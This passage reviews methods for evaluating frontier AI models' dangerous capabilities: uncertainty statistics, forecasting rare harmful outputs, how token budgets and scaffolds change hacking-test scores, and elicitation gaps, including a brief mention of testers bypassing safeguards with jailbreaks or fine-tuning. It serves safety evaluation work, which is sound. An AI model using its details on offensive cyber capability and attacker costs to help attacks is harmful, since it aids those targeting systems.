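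One of their rules for comparing models seems too lenient. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's. But a small test can produce a wide interval, which may contain the other model's interval even if the models differ.

A later study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), compared hierarchical models with three other methods. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. This is evidence that pooling makes estimates more stable, as it is designed to do, but stable estimates can still be wrong.

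There is no settled statistical standard yet. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing Pass@k with Bayesian estimates of the success rate, because Pass@k often ranks models inconsistently when there are few attempts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a non-Bayesian software package but acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies. It also warns that people may ignore the uncertainty even when the error bars are right.

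### Forecasting what a small test would miss

Testers can estimate Pass@k directly only up to the number of attempts they have made. If a model succeeds on three of ten attempts, 231 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain at least one success, so the estimate of Pass@5 is 92%. Testers with only ten attempts would have to forecast Pass@1,000.

Researchers often make such forecasts by plotting the Pass@k curve on logarithmic scales, fitting a line to its early part, and extending that line. Kazdan and colleagues found this unreliable, partly because the curve may become straight only at large k. They instead estimated how success rates vary across tasks, assuming that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They also used more of their attempts on the hardest tasks. Their forecasts matched the results of 10,000 attempts per task more closely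 than forecasts from earlier methods did.

At large k, the answer depends almost entirely on how many tasks have success rates just above zero. A small test provides little information about those tasks, so the forecast relies heavily on the assumed curve.

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful output, even if none had done so yet. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. They then extended the line to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any prompt in a much larger set.

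For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful output 0.1% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Extending the same line gives about 5% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low, the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that.

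Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a proxy for whether a model gives useful instructions. The researchers also assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, while going from a thousand prompts to a billion would mean forecasting six.

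Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, showed how the method can fail. It depends on the highest scores following a straight line well beyond the test data, and on the test including the kinds of prompt that turn out to be most dangerous. If one prompt in a hundred million leads to a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. A failure here was only a reply that began with an offensive word, but no formula can predict rare failures of any kind if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones.

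One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A government tester could not do this alone, because the developer would have to release the retrained model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how likely rare harmful replies to a given prompt are. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change mathematically. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 tries would have only a 5% chance of producing at least one such reply. The method requires access to the model's internals, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many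 severe failures may itself be dangerous.

These forecasts are hard to apply to the institutes' hacking tests. Testers can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence with one pass through the model, but an agent may take a hundred steps to attack a server, and testers can learn its success rate only by running it repeatedly. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. At $100 per attempt, 1,000 attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $4 million.

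## Experiments that vary the computing budget of a test

Testers can use more computation on a test by repeating a task or by raising the token budget so that each attempt runs longer. Until late 2025, raising the token budget rarely changed the result, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from an error. UK AISI and others have since run newer models with budgets ten or more times the usual size. Hacking scores kept rising as the budget grew, but scores on some other kinds of test hardly changed.

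### One long attempt or many short ones

An agent with 30 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or make ten separate attempts of 3 million tokens each. Researchers call these serial and parallel scaling. In a long attempt, the agent can explore, notice a mistake and build on what it has already done. Separate attempts help when the agent tends to pick a bad approach early and stay with it, because each attempt starts fresh.

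Whether one long attempt or many short ones work better depends on the task. If no run can finish a task in under 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 3 million tokens will all fail, but one attempt of 30 million may succeed. If a model gets a question right 20% of the time within 3 million tokens and further thinking doesn't help, one long attempt still has a 20% chance of success, while ten short ones have an 89% chance of producing at least one right answer (1 − 0.8^10). The Pass@k formula covers only repeated attempts of a fixed length, so testers can't use it to predict the result of a longer attempt.

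*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten short attempts on the same total budget, scoring the short attempts by Pass@10. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software. A software agent has to read and run the code before it can fix anything, and a very short attempt may end before then. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the three newest models did better with one long attempt, though the researchers used only 12 of the problems.

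Testers draw a capability curve by running each attempt up to a high token limit and recording how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that succeeded within that budget. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task with a limit of 50 million tokens. Three succeed, after 1 million, 6 million and 40 million tokens, and two fail. The agent's score is 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. Testers who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded the third success as a failure.

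If the curve of score against computing budget is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, even with the same scaffold. A flat curve is better evidence that the budget was large enough, though it can also result from a time limit, a cap on messages or a scaffold that loses the record of earlier work.

Estimating low-budget scores from a long run also assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller token budget. An agent that can track its remaining tokens may submit an answer sooner when few are left. METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, raised this problem in a 2026 review of capability metrics and wrote that the size of the effect is unclear.

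### Hacking tests with 50 million tokens

In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, published results from raising the limits on their private hacking tasks. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or steps by the agent. They tested models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI added a tool that condenses the earlier part of the record when the record grows too long for the model to take in at once.

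Success rates kept rising with the budget, and rose more for the newer models. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve an additional 8% or so of UK AISI's tasks. McFadyen and colleagues later used data from the same suite and counted 71 tasks in it, so 8% is probably about six tasks. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

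The runs were fairly cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, UK AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, and testers would pay this again for every new model and every change to the scaffold.

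UK AISI listed several limitations. The results come only from hacking tasks. The institute could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold, though models released at different times gained different amounts with the same type of scaffold. It also had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, so more data could change the curves.

Lyptus Research, a separate group, also found that the token budget had a large effect. It estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks when given 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours when given 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

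### Extending the line beyond the data

To illustrate what testers could miss, UK AISI described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.64 doublings, so the success rate would rise by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

| Token budget | Success rate on the straight line |
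|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.4% |
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 100 million | 35.4% |
| 410 billion | 100% |

Testers who stopped at 2 million tokens would miss five out of every six successes that a 50-million-token budget allows. With a limit of 10 million, they would still measure a success rate 12.5 percentage points lower than at 50 million. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model reached 20%, the model would fall below that threshold under either of the smaller limits but above it in the 50-million-token test.

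Scores at 2 million and 10 million tokens can't replace more expensive tests at larger budgets. A line through the two scores gives a negative success rate at 1 million tokens and would pass 100% at a large enough budget, so it can't hold everywhere, and the two scores don't show where the actual success rate will depart from it.

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the straight line by looking at individual tasks. On any one task, the number of tokens that successful runs need varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success stays near zero until the budget approaches that number and then climbs quickly. If the tasks in a test need very different numbers of tokens, each doubling of the budget brings a few more tasks within reach, and the average success rate rises steadily. The slope then depends on which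 tasks the testers chose. Even if it was steep before, it will fall once few tasks remain that the model could solve with somewhat more tokens.

Jorgensen and colleagues also found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve. However, they could tell successive generations of models apart using only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation had five runs at each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens in all. Short runs may therefore show that a new model is better than the last one, but not how much it could do with a large token budget.

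A single run is a particularly poor basis for a forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether forecasters could predict an AI research agent's later progress from the first 5% to 20% of its run. None of the forecasters, which included the recent language models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did better than simply guessing that the score would stay the same. Progress came in sudden steps separated by long flat stretches, during which the language models often predicted gains that never came. With several runs of each task, they became better at ranking tasks by how much room for improvement was left. These agents were trying to improve a score gradually, while most hacking tasks are scored only as success or failure, so a partial run of a hacking task may be even less informative.

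### Seven benchmarks in different fields

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, investigated how far the hacking results apply to other kinds of tasks. They tested three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five non-hacking benchmarks. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. They added earlier UK AISI data from two hacking tests, the capture-the-flag suite and the simulated network called The Last Ones.

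This table gives the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the study's budget. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
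| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied between models, with a spread of about 11 points for FrontierMath and 10 for Humanity's Last Exam, almost as large as the gains themselves.

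UK AISI's public summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports a much larger gain for software, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. It measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the table starts at 7.3 million and 16 million. Most of the gain therefore comes at budgets that some published software tests already allow, but a tester with a limit of 1 million tokens would miss it. For mathematics and academic questions, the summary reports a gain of about 22%.

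HealthBench was the clearest exception. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the study allowed more than 600 times as many. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. A model giving medical advice in a test has no patient to check its advice against. McFadyen and colleagues add that the questions may depend mainly on knowledge, that the language model grading the answers may not recognise further improvement, or that the scaffold may not suit the task.

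The two feedback conditions provide some evidence for UK AISI's explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing the model to resubmit added 25 points when it received feedback on whether its answer was right, and only 9 when it didn't. But on the mathematics, command-line and medical tests, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

Even in tests without feedback, the researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct, though a real user would not know which answer to trust. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. The gains therefore apply more readily to hacking, where an attacker can see whether the attack has worked, than to advice on a biology experiment that would take weeks.

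METR also found little benefit from a larger budget on software tasks. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with two commercial ones. One graph suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, might still be improving when it reached the limit of 8 million tokens. A METR researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon "barely changed". The result is preliminary and covers one model in one scaffold, but it agrees with the flat results on SWE-Bench Pro at high budgets. In March, UK AISI cited METR's work as a reason not to assume that its own hacking results hold for all software tasks.

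Many attempts may still improve a model's score where one long attempt has levelled off. The Substack writer joelbkr makes this point about RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. One attempt usually levels off, but a scaffold can run a series of shorter attempts and keep the one with the highest score, because the agent can measure its own score.

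### Longer tasks and faster trends

UK AISI found that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens. It compared how long experts take on a task with the fewest tokens an agent used to complete it, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The number of tokens rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long.

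UK AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. The exponents imply that an hour-long task should need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many. The exponents are probably the better guide, since the institute fitted them to the data.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model UK AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, its 20-hour network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a budget of 10 million, every model would have failed, and the test would not have shown which ones could complete the attack with a larger one.

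However, the time a task takes a human is only loosely related to the number of tokens a model needs. Scaling down from The Last Ones suggests that an eight-hour task should need 12 to 16 million tokens, but Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's separate hacking tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens each. UK AISI acknowledges that the variation around the trend is large, that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty and that the number of tokens needed may fall as models improve.

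The budget also changes the time horizon, because longer tasks tend to need more tokens. UK AISI estimated that for the best models the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is less certain than it looks, because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. UK AISI used a statistical curve that accounts for runs cut off by the budget, but any estimate beyond the longest task depends on the curve's assumed shape.

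The measured speed of progress changes too. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks implied a similar 4.2 months. These checks suggest that the hacking trend does not depend on one unusual model, but they do not test the effect of the budget, because UK AISI limited every model in its own data to 2.5 million tokens.

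When UK AISI later compared budgets for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the newest models gained most from the extra tokens. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year. If its trend were 60% steeper, it would double every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold. UK AISI did not estimate the 2.9-month doubling time, and its comparison covers a shorter period than the 4.7-month trend.

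McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the gain in newer models came from solving harder tasks and solving tasks more consistently, and that their token use fell less regularly. But UK AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### CAISI's budgets and the use of a fixed limit

CAISI has used much lower limits in its published evaluations of Chinese models that had already been released. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it allowed agents 1 million "weighted tokens" on capture-the-flag tasks and on PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language. It allowed 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, an older set of software repair tasks. It kept these limits when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer. CAISI may use other budgets for unreleased models.

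These figures are not directly comparable with UK AISI's 50 million. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines weighted tokens as the sum of all output tokens, 23% of unique input tokens and 2% of total input tokens. Total input is usually by far the largest of the three, because the scaffold resends the record of the model's work at every step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 1 million unique input tokens and has a total input of 20 million. It has used 830,000 weighted tokens (200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000), which is within CAISI's larger limit. UK AISI counts all input and output in full, so it would count 20.2 million tokens for the same run. In this example, CAISI's budget is about half of UK AISI's, although the stated figures differ by a factor of fifty.

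The token weights roughly follow developers' prices. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, new input costs about 17% as much as output, and repeated input about 2%. A limit on weighted tokens is therefore close to a limit on spending.

CAISI acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' and listed the token budget among the likely reasons. Its main purpose was to compare models, so it gave them all the same budget and scaffold. If it had given one model ten times as many tokens as another, nobody could tell how much of the difference in score came from the model. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, while the developer's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

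A tight limit can also keep a test from becoming too easy, which is one reason UK AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens. The low limit does not seem to have changed the result of one comparison. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, and a repeat of the test with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks produced the same pairs.

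The ranking of two models can change with the computing budget, because their capability curves can cross. Suppose model A scores 40% with 2 million tokens and 45% with 50 million, while model B scores 35% and 60%. Model A leads by 5 points at the smaller budget but trails by 15 at the larger one. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range. The METR review similarly treats a single score at a fixed budget as enough if the curve levels off early, but not if it is still rising steeply.

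A low score with a small budget does not show that the model needed more tokens. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 out of 1 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million. On a test of defensive security work in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest using about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek agents.

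Runs with the same token budget can also differ widely in cost. UK AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 71 times. The extra runs might not help much on The Last Ones, since DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far on average than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated attempts at a task beyond a model's ability will all fail. But the cheaper model could be more dangerous on a task that it sometimes solves.

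### Who would spend that much

The prices above weaken the objection that tests with 50-million-token budgets are unrealistic because few attackers would pay that much to solve one security puzzle. An average run at that limit cost UK AISI about $10, and a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At $100 an hour, a person's work on The Last Ones would cost about $2,000. Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on average, so the comparison does not show that $85 buys a finished attack, but $85 is a small budget for work of this kind.

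Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why agents now use more computation. They are taking on larger jobs, which would also cost more for a person to do, and they may be using more computation relative to the human cost of the same job. Only the second would make an agent more expensive than a person. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, for example, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software, but that may be cheap because the job would have taken an engineer weeks.

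The cost per token also falls after a test, and UK AISI warns that abilities too expensive for most people today may become affordable as it does. Research cited in the METR review found that a fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, although reaching the best available performance continues to cost more. A dangerous ability that appears only at high computing budgets may therefore be rare at first but become cheap to use within a year or two.

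A state or a large criminal group can already pay for hundreds of long runs against a valuable target, and McFadyen and colleagues argue that the high end of the curve is informative about attackers with such resources. The low end is informative about attackers with little money. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish results at small budgets too, but not to limit the test to them.

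### Choosing a budget

An attacker has to pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is very high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

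Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task. With a limit of $5 each, all ten spend the full $5 and one succeeds, so the cost per success is $50. With a limit of $10, three more succeed after spending $8 each. The total rises to $89, and the cost per success falls to about $22. With a limit of $40, one more succeeds after spending $30, and the other five spend their whole budget. The total rises to $259 for five successes, or about $52 each.

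UK AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the low point of this curve to measure ability without overspending. This is useful for judging whether an attack would be profitable, but less so for finding the capability ceiling. In the example, a $10 limit gives the lowest cost per success but misses the fifth success, and a well-funded attacker might be willing to pay $52.

Methods for stopping hopeless runs early have a similar weakness. *EarlyEval* (2026) presents a program that predicts from an agent's behaviour whether the agent will succeed, and ends the run once the prediction reaches a high enough confidence level. On three benchmarks of agent tasks, this saved a substantial share of the tokens and largely preserved the models' success rates and rankings. A safety tester would need to know how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded later, because an attempt that looks hopeless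 at 10 million tokens may succeed at 40 million.

UK AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as the budget rises. In *The Inference Gap* (2026), Caparelli Piochi proposes instead that developers declare the largest computing budget a deployed model can use and that evaluators test dangerous abilities at that budget. This would tie the test to the product, but he notes that it works only where the provider controls the computers. Anyone who can download a model can run it with as much computing power as they like.

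It is also hard to tell when a curve has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues take the score's gain over the last doubling of the budget and calculate how much the score would rise over a tenfold increase at the same rate. They call growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points per doubling. By this measure, all ten models they examined were still improving on the capture-the-flag suite at 50 million tokens. But each model made only 355 attempts (five at each of 71 tasks), so one success adds 0.28 points, and a second success in the last doubling is enough to move a model above the threshold.

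Results at the largest token budgets may also come from fewer runs than results at smaller ones. UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones with 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. If a model had a 20% chance of finishing the attack with the full budget, all five runs would fail about a third of the time (0.8^5).

McFadyen and colleagues found that 69% of 61 sources of published scores for the five benchmarks outside hacking, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, gave no token budget. Even a stated budget can mislead readers if they take a score that stays flat as the budget changes as proof that more tokens would not help. *Beyond Success Rate* replayed completed hacking runs with lower spending limits to see how much scores would drop. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score hardly changed, but its original runs had such a low limit that the replay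 could show almost nothing about larger budgets.

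## Experiments that vary the effort spent on drawing out abilities

More computation can raise a model's score, and so can more work by the testers. Two teams can test the same model with the same token budget and get different results if one team writes clearer prompts, builds better tools or trains the model further. The elicitation gap is the difference between the abilities evaluators draw out of a model in the time they have and those a determined user draws out later.

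Nobody can measure this gap on the day of a test, because later users haven't done their work yet. Researchers keep the model fixed, compare a low-effort set-up with a high-effort one, and use the difference as a rough guide. Published differences range from almost nothing to tens of percentage points, though some of that variation comes from small or uneven comparisons rather than real differences.

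### What each method requires

Prompts are the easiest to change, and testers need only ordinary access to the model to do it. They rewrite the instructions, add a few solved examples, or adjust settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. US AISI and UK AISI chose their temperature setting in 2024 because it had done best in simple trials. METR (2024) spent only a day or two on prompts for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and thought that more work would probably have raised the model's score.

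Tools and scaffolds also need only ordinary access, but someone has to program them, read transcripts and fix what goes wrong. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others. In 2024, UK AISI planned to complete a round of tests with tailored elicitation in one to two weeks, so several engineers would have to share that much tuning.

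Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it usually takes little computing power. Testers need suitable examples and either the developer's fine-tuning service or the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. METR could use only OpenAI's service, which trained models to imitate example answers. It thought full access to the weights might produce substantially stronger results.

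Testers can quickly start using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but normally only the developer can supply one. Without it, they have to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks or fine-tuning before they can measure the model's abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post about the first version of that model, argued that UK AISI seemed to have had only shallow access, and that users with more time and newer techniques might therefore find dangerous abilities the institute had missed. The post inferred the shallow access mainly from Anthropic's silence about it, which is weak evidence, but testers who do have only shallow access could still miss abilities in this way.

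METR (2024) aimed for an evaluation of a model's ability to act autonomously that a small team could complete, elicitation included, in about a month with a few million dollars.

### Biology questions with and without tools

US AISI tested o1 with and without tools on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences and 33 about molecular cloning. With tools, o1 could run Python programs that used standard biology packages, for example to design primers or simulate a cloning step.

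With tools, o1 scored "significantly higher" on the sequence questions, coming close to human experts, but only marginally higher on the cloning questions. US AISI and UK AISI show these scores in bar charts and give no percentages for the comparison.

The tools made an even clearer difference for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found it significantly weaker than human experts on the sequence questions without tools, but slightly better than them with tools. Testers who left out the tools would have reached the opposite conclusion, and their comparison would have been unfair because the experts were allowed tools. On cloning, the tools had no clear effect on Claude.

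US AISI needed several trial runs to get this benefit, after which it adjusted the tools to prevent common errors such as mishandled special characters in the input. It still called the o1 set-up "fairly basic" and suggested that web search, access to scientific papers or tools made for these tasks could raise the score further. It did not try the Python tools on the other three question sets because it did not expect them to help.

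Adding a tool can also lower a score if the model uses it and makes a mistake, so testers have to run the test both with and without tools.

### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to compare many different techniques, which they called post-training enhancements, on one scale. They measured each technique by its "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

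One case was AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind. A small version with added techniques solved 7.5% of a set of programming problems, while a larger version without them solved 6.7%. The larger version took about six times as much compute to train, so the techniques improved performance by at least as much as a sixfold increase in training compute.

Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost. However, some techniques greatly increased the computation needed to run the model. A search scaffold raised GPT-3.5's score on one programming test above that of GPT-4 with a simple prompt, but used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

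These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers whose authors had reason to pick benchmarks on which their technique did well. A very high ratio can also mean that more training hardly helps on that benchmark, in which case it is weak evidence of the technique's value. And the gains from different techniques can't simply be multiplied together. When AlphaCode's developers added six techniques to the larger version one after another, its score rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but it fell slightly after three of the six additions.

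METR's 2024 experiment was closer to an outside tester's situation. METR tested a series of GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks that it had not used in developing them, including programming, server repair and research questions. With the same basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks, and the further-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

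The 8-point gain is more relevant to a government institute than the 25-point one, because the institute normally receives a model that has already had most of the developer's training. METR tentatively concluded that it was hard to improve dramatically on a model that its developer had already trained competently to act as an agent, though it still expected a good deal of room for improvement.

The experiment could overstate or understate the gains from extra effort. METR had included some kinds of task only after seeing an agent succeed on them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. But few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities, and OpenAI may have trained its models less for those, which would make it easier for others to improve the models' performance on them. METR also found that a poor scaffold can lower performance. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than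 METR's own simplest agent using the same model.

### Changing only the scaffold

More recent experiments have mostly varied the scaffold. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-Bench Verified tasks with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. This result comes from one model on one test.

Starace's own experiment covered five models and three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, the kind the two institutes had used in 2024. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan before starting. Each model tried each question three times with each scaffold. Starace had published the hypotheses beforehand.

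On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. A software fault stopped many of the Claude runs with the two more elaborate scaffolds, and these figures count every stopped run as a wrong answer. Excluding the runs affected by the fault doubles the gap for Opus to 28 points.

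Part of the 28-point difference may come from the tools, since the simple scaffold had an interactive web browser and the other two had a search tool. Leaving out the stopped runs could also favour the elaborate scaffolds if the fault occurred more often on difficult questions. A gap as small as 6 points may be mostly chance, because the best of three noisy scores will nearly always be higher than the worst.

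Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions once the faulty runs were removed. This contradicted Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, Opus did best with the simple loop, though only by about 3 points. Testers who chose a scaffold based on easy tasks could therefore have picked the wrong one for the hard tasks.

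In programming, the choice of scaffold often affects token use more than success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. But tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three scaffolds on 642 software tasks, and Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another. Under a fixed token budget, a scaffold that uses more tokens can therefore lower a model's score because the model runs out of tokens.

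Other programming results show bigger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. It also cites a difference of nearly 48 points for a single model on a smaller test. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5% when the researchers replaced their general scaffold with Anthropic's, though they tried this on only ten scenarios. The researchers suggest that developers train models to work with the developers' own tools. If so, an institute that runs every model in one general scaffold will tend to underestimate what models can do for customers who use the developer's software.

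Small tests can make these effects look larger than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried several scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's score ranged from 40% to 67%, a difference of four tasks. When the researchers repeated one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its score rose by two tasks, from 73% to 87%. Chance could therefore account for much of GPT-4o's range.

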